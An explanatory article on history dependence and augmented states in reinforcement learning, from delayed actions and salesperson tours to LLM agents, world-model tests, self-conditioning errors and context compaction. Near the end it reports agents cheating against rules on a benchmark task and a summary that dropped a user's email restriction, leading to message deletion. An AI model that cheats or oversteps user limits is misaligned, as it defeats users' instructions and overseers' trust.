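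In general, the state should include the pending actions. Liotet reads the theorem more narrowly, as a result about which policies are best among those that don't use the queue of pending actions, and points out that leaving the queue out makes the task partially observed. The disagreement matters less in practice because Delayed-Q uses the queue. Derman and colleagues count this use of the queue as part of the policy's dependence on time.

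Different queues can still lead to the same cell. If the robot was last seen in the corner of a dry grid, the pending moves "right, up" and "up, right" both put it in the same cell. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, merge augmented states that imply the same probabilities for the current state. They prove that in a deterministic world merging loses nothing and leaves at most |S| states, so the robot's 10^8 augmented states shrink to 100. The amount of data that suffices for learning is then of the same order as without a delay.

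On a slippery floor, this kind of merging can lose reward. Liotet gives an example with a delay of two steps in which the agent is equally likely to be in either of two states and has two more actions to choose. On one route, chance acted early, so the agent will find out which state it was in before choosing its second action. On the other route, chance acted late, and the agent must choose both actions without knowing. These are the average rewards if it makes the best possible second choice:

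| First action | Chance acted early | Chance acted late |
|---|---|---|
| a | 15 | 10 |
| b | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The two routes are equally likely. An agent that sees its pending actions knows which route it is on, so it chooses a on the first and b on the second, and earns 13.75 on average. An agent that knows only the probabilities for its current state has to treat both routes alike, and earns 12.5 whichever action it picks.

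Beliefs were enough in the office corridor because each observation arrived immediately. With a delay, some observations have not yet arrived, so two agents with the same belief may soon learn different things. For random worlds, Lee and colleagues therefore merge augmented states only approximately, and prove a limit on how much reward this can lose.

### Rules about the path

Some tasks have rules that depend on what the agent has already done. The size of the augmented state depends on what the rule requires the agent to remember. On a grid of 100 cells:

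| Rule | Fact to add | Number of augmented states |
|---|---|---|
| Use the lift at most five times | Uses left | 100 × 6 = 600 |
| Visit three rooms in a fixed order | Rooms visited so far, 0 to 3 | 100 × 4 = 400 |
| Visit 20 rooms in any order | Which rooms are done | 100 × 2^20, about 105 million |
| Never enter the same cell twice | Which cells are used up | Up to 100 × 2^99, about 6 × 10^31 |

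Tracking a budget of B uses multiplies the number of states by B + 1, and tracking an ordered checklist of k items multiplies it by k + 1. These factors don't depend on how long the task lasts, so the reply works almost as well as it did without the rule. Tracking visits to a set of n places multiplies the number of states by 2^n, because the agent may need to distinguish every possible combination of places visited, though not the order of its visits.

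Even the largest of these state spaces can have a simple solution. On a dry grid, a robot that starts in the corner can go along the first row, back along the second, and so on, visiting every cell exactly once. This is a stationary policy with one entry per cell, so it needs no record of where the robot has been. The robot needs that record when something can disturb the route, or when it has to choose the route itself.

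### A tour of 20 cities

A salesperson has to leave home, visit 19 other cities once each and come back by the shortest route. There are 19! possible orders, or about 1.2 × 10^17.

The rest of the trip depends only on the current city and the set of cities already visited, not on the order of the earlier visits. If the salesperson has visited ten cities and is now in the last of them, they could have visited the other nine in 9!, or 362,880, different orders, all of which leave the same problem to solve.

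Let d(c, c′) be the distance between two cities, and let V(D, c) be the length of the shortest way to finish the tour from city c after visiting the set of cities D. Then

V(D, c) = min_{c′ not in D} [ d(c, c′) + V(D ∪ {c′}, c′) ]

When D contains all 19 cities, V(D, c) is the distance home. The equation for V is the Bellman equation with a minimum instead of a maximum. Backward induction solves it by starting with the full set and working down to the empty one.

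The current city can be any of 19, and each of the other 18 has either been visited or not. That gives 19 × 2^18, or about 5 million, pairs of visited set and current city. Solving all of them takes around 45 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. There are about 24 billion times as many orders of visiting the cities as there are pairs.

But even after merging routes, the number of pairs grows exponentially, slightly more than doubling with each extra city. With 40 cities there are about 10^13 pairs, far fewer than the 2 × 10^46 possible orders but already awkward to store. Adding 20 more cities would multiply the number of pairs by more than a million.

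Once someone has found the best tour, the salesperson can follow it using a table with 20 entries, such as "from Lyon, go to Dijon", without remembering the visited set. The large table was needed only to find the tour. Similarly, the combination lock had a short list of correct moves that was hard to find by chance.

A new map makes both tables useless, because all the distances change. A system that reliably found the shortest tour on unfamiliar maps would have to compute a great deal after seeing each one, and comparing partial tours is an obvious way to do it. A system that only had to find a reasonably short tour might need only a rule such as "go to the nearest city not yet visited".

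### Goals judged in a single run

A goal can also depend on the whole path without containing an explicit rule. One example is exploration, where the aim is to spread visits evenly over the states. Researchers often measure this by entropy,

H(d) = −Σ_s d(s) log₂ d(s)

where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal.

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, consider an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. A person would explore one room and then the other. A memoryless agent can choose a room at random each time it is in the middle, but half the time it will explore the same room twice.

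If we treat each room as a single state, the person's visits have an entropy of one bit in every episode. The coin-tosser's visits have an entropy of one bit in half the episodes and zero in the rest, an average of 0.5 bits. But if we pool the visits from many episodes before computing the entropy, it is one bit for both, because both spend half their time in each room.

Mutti and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the goal depends on average visits over many runs, a Markov policy can do as well as any other, by the construction in the Derman–Strauch theorem. If the goal is the expected entropy of a single run, some deterministic policy that uses the history is always optimal, while even the best Markov policy may do worse. They also prove that finding the best history-dependent policy is NP-hard.

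In the two-room example, a clock would be enough, because the agent could go left at the start and right at half-time. But suppose a sloping floor first sends it into one of the rooms at random. When it gets back to the middle, the clock doesn't show which room it has explored, and a memoryless agent will choose the wrong one half the time. One bit of memory solves the problem. With more states, the agent may need to count its visits to each one, and there are exponentially many possible sets of counts.

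This matters for agents that get only one attempt. A rescue robot that searches the same half of a building twice has failed, even if a thousand such robots would cover the building evenly.

### When memory cannot help

Gimbert, in *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes*, gives conditions under which an agent gains nothing by remembering its path. The task has finitely many states and actions and never ends. Each step has a label, such as a reward, and a payoff function φ gives a score to the infinite sequence of labels. The function has to meet two conditions:

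- **Prefix independence.** Removing any finite beginning leaves the score unchanged, so φ(uv) = φ(v) for every finite sequence u and infinite sequence v.
- **Submixing.** If we cut two sequences into pieces and alternate between them, the combined sequence scores no higher than the better of the two.

If both hold, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. They hold for the long-run average reward, for the highest or lowest reward that keeps recurring, and for parity conditions, which computer scientists use to express logical specifications.

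Budgets, checklists and tours violate prefix independence, because what the agent has already done affects what it still has to do. Submixing rules out goals that reward variety. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it visits both rooms infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Removing the first million steps doesn't change the score, so this goal is prefix-independent. But staying in either room scores 0, while alternating between them scores 1. A deterministic stationary policy always makes the same choice between the rooms, so it scores 0. One bit of memory or a coin toss at every visit to the middle would fix this.

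Gimbert's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, discounted reward is not prefix-independent, since the earliest rewards count most, but it still always has an optimal stationary policy.

### Two problems with a searchless chess agent

Several chess rules depend on past moves. A player may castle only if the king and the rook have not moved, and may claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. FEN, the standard notation for chess positions, records whether each side may still castle and how long it has been since the last capture or pawn move. It is already an augmented state in this respect, and its move counter works like a budget.

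Chess also has a rule that a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but FEN does not list earlier positions. The networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations received only the FEN description, so their input lacked part of the state. A network could rate a move as winning when the move would draw the game by repetition.

To deal with this, the researchers added a check outside the network. If a move would complete a threefold repetition, the program sets its predicted chance of winning to 50 per cent before choosing. The check covers only the next move, so the agent still can't avoid positions in which its opponent can force a repetition later. A complete solution would give the network every position since the last capture or pawn move, because earlier ones can't recur. There are far too many such lists for a table to have an entry for each,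 but checking whether a position is on a list is easy.

The agent also wavered when it was winning easily. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score. The researchers converted all such reports to a 100 per cent chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five had the same value. In one game the agent could have forced mate in three with a knight move but chose a different knight move that led to mate in five. On the next turn it might start on another winning plan. Sometimes it never delivered checkmate, and it could then draw or even lose.

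Ruoss and colleagues say that solving either problem requires some access to the game's history. This is right for repetition, but wavering seems to have a different cause. The board determines how far away mate is, and a policy that always chose the fastest mate would get closer with every move, without remembering any plan. The training target left out this distance. The robot on the grid would have the same problem if its values recorded only whether it could eventually reach the charger. Every cell would score 100 per cent, and the robot might wander forever. The penalty for each move made cells nearer the charger worth more, so the robot moved towards it. In chess, multiplying the value of a win by 0.99 for each move it takes would make mate in three worth about 0.97 and mate in five about 0.95.

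The fix for wavering doesn't involve history either. When the network gives all of its top five moves a winning chance above 99 per cent, the program uses Stockfish to confirm this and then plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. This makes the agent's play consistent from one move to the next, but it also means that Stockfish, which searches, chooses the moves in overwhelmingly won positions.

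## Language-model agents that act on a growing transcript

An agent built on a language model usually has the whole history as input, unlike the chess networks, whose input included too little of the past to detect a repetition. The model predicts the next piece of text, or token, from the text so far, which is its *context*. In an agent, the context is a transcript of the instructions, everything the model has written and every tool result. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) follows common practice in treating an agent's task as a POMDP, where the true state, such as the contents of a database, is hidden and the policy is a function of the conversation history.

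If the transcript is the state, the policy is Markov, as it is for any agent whose state is its whole history. But the agent only adds text to the transcript, so two transcripts that differ at some step never merge, and the graph of states is again a tree.

Suppose a coding agent has to make ten independent edits to a project. It can make them in 10!, or about 3.6 million, different orders. Every order produces the same files but a different transcript. A table with one entry per transcript would need millions of entries for a situation that calls for one reaction, and the novelty argument would hold for such a table. A language model, however, may respond to all these transcripts in the same way, and the reply to the novelty argument applies to the model only to the extent that it does so.

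Some training methods merge histories that reach the same situation. Repeated attempts at a task often do, for example by arriving at the same page of search results in an online shop. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) groups the steps that start there and compares how the different actions turned out, much as temporal difference learning pooled the visitors who reached the checkout.

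The model still receives a different transcript at each of those steps, which can bias the comparison, according to *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026). Matching steps by what the agent currently sees can also group steps that should be kept separate, because the same observation can occur at different stages of a task (*BLPO*, 2026). For example, an agent looking at search results may or may not have already bought the first item on its list.

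### Taxi routes that end at the same corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised a test of whether a model treats equivalent histories alike. It applies to worlds with finitely many states and deterministic transitions, where each state allows some moves and forbids others. The test has two measures:

- *Compression* uses two histories that lead to the same state. Any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both.
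- *Distinction* uses two histories that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal after only one of them, and the measure is how well the model identifies these.

A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold, which was 1 per cent in the main tests.

Checking only whether a model's next move is legal would reveal little about whether it tracks the state. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

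Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers on taxi routes, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The state is the current intersection together with the destination, so there are about 21 million states. One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three almost always chose a legal next turn, but they did very differently on the new measures. The last three columns show how often a network completed a valid route when the experimenters sometimes replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one:

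| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of unfamiliar pairs of origin and destination. After a detour, it should therefore usually have been able to find a route from the taxi's current corner if given a new transcript starting there. It failed when continuing the original transcript, apparently because that transcript contained a turn an efficient driver would not have made. The novelty argument describes this network fairly well.

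The random-walk network performed much better, and its compression score of 0.50 may understate its performance. A pair of routes fails if the model wrongly rejects any of the continuations tried. With 30 continuations per pair, a model with an independent 2.3 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each one would fail on half the pairs.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer, but it scored only 0.21 on compression because, when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each.

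### Inside the taxi network

A model can fail the compression test even if its activations indicate that both routes end at the same place. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including 94 that had failed the compression test, the activations at the end of each route indicated the correct shared intersection.

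The network also uses this information. The researchers took rides that were one move from the destination and edited the activations to place the taxi at a different neighbouring intersection. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct move from the new position. It seems to keep a running estimate of the taxi's position. Erasing its estimates from recent steps made the current position harder to read, but erasing the list of past moves did not. In effect, the network had learned to extract an approximate state from the transcript.

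The model fails mainly when a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, which almost never happened in training. The signal for the current intersection weakens, and signals for other intersections can override it. Beckmann and colleagues kept pairs of routes fixed but moved the destination further away, which made the continuations longer. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although both routes still indicated the same intersection in 99.8 per cent of cases. The score therefore depends partly on how hard the rest of the ride is.

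Strengthening the correct signal throughout each ride raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success in a severe detour test from 63 to 72 per cent, but 28 per cent of attempts still failed. The activations also reflect how many moves the taxi has made, which is not part of the state, so the network can locate two histories at the same corner and still treat them differently in some ways.

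The training data made a large difference. The researchers could reliably identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from the activations of the network trained on random walks, but only 13 and 17 per cent from those of the two networks trained on efficient routes. Random walks reach each intersection by many routes, which may reward a network for treating those routes alike. However, there were also far more random walks (91 million) than shortest paths (2.9 million), so the variety of routes may not be the only reason.

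Changing what the network predicts may also help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several future tokens at once during training improved compression in networks that learned from shortest paths.

### Errors that stay in the transcript

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studies a task in which almost all of the past is irrelevant. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The previous total and the new word make up the whole state. The model has nothing to plan, because the user supplies the words.

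Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best in the main test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If a model has a constant accuracy p on each turn, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after

ln 0.5 / ln p

turns, which is 69 turns for an accuracy of 99 per cent. In the experiment, accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

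To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the transcripts so that a chosen share of each model's earlier answers was wrong, then checked only whether the model updated the last total correctly. Adding 12 to a wrong total of 340 is no harder than adding it to the right total of 352, so earlier errors would make no difference to a state-conditioned policy. But the more errors the transcript contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

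Larger models were better at handling long transcripts that contained no errors, and the largest were almost perfect on them at turn 100. However, larger models still performed worse on transcripts full of errors than on error-free ones.

One remedy was to delete old turns. The fewer recent turns remained in the context, the longer a 12-billion-parameter model kept going. This worked because the task is Markov, so the model needed nothing from the deleted text.

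Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or leaving their earlier reasoning out of the transcript may have helped. Acting on a transcript therefore does not always cause self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning also seems to occur outside the laboratory task. Sinha and colleagues estimated that between 20 and 48 per cent of annotated failures on three agent benchmarks resembled it, though they had to judge this by reading the annotations. Deleting earlier steps from the transcript would be riskier in those tasks, because a failed attempt can show the agent what not to try again.

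### A million moves without a transcript

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) removed the transcript entirely. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution rarely succeeded with more than six disks, which take 63 moves.

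Meyerson and colleagues made a fresh call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current configuration of disks and the previous move. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model replied with a move and the resulting configuration, and both went into the next prompt.

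The prompt includes the previous move because the strategy refers to it. Only one bit of information about that move matters, so including it augments the state only slightly. There are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible configurations, and the model had probably never seen most of those it met, but the same two sentences applied to all of them.

Even a very reliable model would fail at this length without some way to correct errors. With an accuracy of 99.9 per cent per move, the chance of a perfect run is less than one in 10^455. The system therefore sampled several answers for each move and stopped when one was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is correct with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins with probability

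p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any mistake in the whole run is about one in 1,000. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

The system also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, including any whose configuration did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. It completed the task without an error. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed roughly the same as the number of disks increased, as one would expect if the difficulty of a move depends on the state rather than the length of the task.

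Voting works only if the correct answer is the most likely one in every state. One move took 18 votes because the model repeatedly misidentified which disk was on top of a peg. The correct answer eventually won, but in a slightly more misleading configuration a wrong answer could have won and made the run fail.

### A few states that a model keeps getting wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found states of this kind in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of cells contains N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The two colours must swap sides by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over a checker of the other colour, and no checker may move backwards. The solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. As with the Towers of Hanoi, each prompt contained the strategy and the current position, and the model wrote the next move and the next board.

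These are the shares of runs that solved the puzzle. Voting required a lead of three:

| Model | N | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | Voting with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

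With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the 288-move puzzle but never solved the 255-move one, so length cannot explain the difference. Most moves in the shorter puzzle were easy for it, but in a few states it chose the wrong move more than half the time.

When a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, taking more votes makes an error more likely. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong answer has a probability of 0.6, the correct answer wins 23 per cent of the time when the required lead is three votes, and only 2 per cent when it is ten. The difficult states differed between models, so combining several models might help.

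Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to have the model write out the next eight moves whenever its first answers for a state disagree. It does this from both the current state and the one before it. Their system discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made, then takes a vote on the next move. For the hardest state of the 255-move puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that state, 74 per cent of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

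So the model responded differently to the same board depending on the text before it, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, but here the extra text helped. A perfect state-conditioned policy would have done as well without it.

In this kind of look-ahead, the model follows the strategy for a few more moves and does not search for a better plan. Combining answers from different starting points mattered most. Without it, o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers per side fell from 76 per cent to zero. When the model wrote only as many moves as it needed to reach the current decision, the success rate fell to 28 per cent. The full method used about seven million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for simple voting.

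Unlike Meyerson and colleagues' system, Pushkin and Abbé's voting system did not discard suspicious answers. This may matter a lot, because o4-mini usually chose the right move and then copied the board incorrectly, leaving out a checker from a long row of the same colour. Counting the checkers would have caught many of those errors. Pushkin and Abbé also suggest numbering the checkers, since the numbered disks in the Towers of Hanoi seem easier to copy.

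### What the puzzles leave out

The prompts for both puzzles supplied the strategy, so the planning was finished before the first call, as it was when an engineer filled in the robot's table. The results show that a model can carry out a very long task from short descriptions of the state, but not that it could have found the strategy itself, or whether finding it would have required search.

The models also received no external feedback. In the slippery corridor, the robot observed its real cell after every move, so a failed move did not make its next observation wrong. In the puzzles, each call started from the configuration that the previous call wrote. If one call left out a checker, all later calls worked from an incorrect board and had no record of the correct one. In this respect, the puzzles are harder than ordinary agent work, where the agent can usually open a file to check its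 contents. A short program that updated the board would have removed most of o4-mini's errors.

### Replacing the transcript with a summary

In most tasks, nobody can write a short prompt in advance that contains everything the agent will need, so the transcript grows until it nearly fills the model's context window, the limit on how much text the model can take in. Many systems then have a model summarize the work so far, replace the transcript with the summary, and continue. According to *Slipstream* (2026), this process, called *context compaction*, is now a routine part of long tasks.

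Summarizing a transcript deliberately merges histories, because the agent then treats all transcripts with the same summary alike. The summary works as a state if it keeps every fact that later decisions depend on. It can also remove old mistakes that might lead to new ones. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes problems with two ways of timing summaries. If the system waits until the context window is nearly full, outdated and mistaken text influences the model for many steps. If it summarizes at fixed intervals, it may interrupt a subtask and delete something the model still needs.

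*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested compaction on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing the results of a research paper or rebuilding a program from its behaviour. The experiments varied how much text could accumulate before each summary. At the lowest limit, the GPT models wrote between 15 and 28 summaries per run on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every limit. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at higher ones. With only a few tasks and two runs per setting, the experiments could have missed smaller effects.

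The files probably explain much of this, because they act as external memory. An agent that forgets what it has written can open the project and look, but it can't recover facts this way if they exist only in the transcript.

The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet, that appeared only in the first message. Although the summary prompt explicitly called for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a rule omitted from one summary rarely reappears in later ones.

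The loss slowed after the first summary, however. About 69 per cent of the rules survived one summary, and 36 per cent survived ten. If each later summary had kept the same share as the first, only 3 per cent would have survived ten. Differences between models may account for part of this gap. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary on average, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Some agents in these runs did cheat, but they started before the first summary, so forgetting the rules cannot explain why they began.

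Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a summary. The summaries lost 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model summarizing its work keeps the information it needs to continue, and that it can continue without a record of what it must not do.

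*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example of a summary that omits a user's restriction on handling email and turns the task into deleting promotional messages and spam. Salle and colleagues report that only about 17 per cent of the constraints in that study survived, though the study tested mostly open-weight models with smaller context windows.

The agent reads a prohibition once and may need it much later, like the sign in the T-maze. Whether a summary is a good enough state therefore depends on the goal. A summary that omits the ban on internet use may be enough for the agent to write a program that passes every test, but not enough for it to do so in the way the user asked.

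Developers have begun to train models to write better summaries. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an open model to do coding tasks and to summarize its progress. The trained model solved 66.4 per cent of the problems in one benchmark and 26.2 per cent in another, 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points more than the original model with compaction. Some of that gain may come from practice at coding rather than from better summaries.

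It is hard to tell which summaries deserve credit for a success. *RECAP* (2026) explains that a summary's effect depends on many later actions and often on further summaries, while the reward arrives only at the end. If that reward is based only on the finished program, training also does little to favour summaries that preserve a rule about how to write it.
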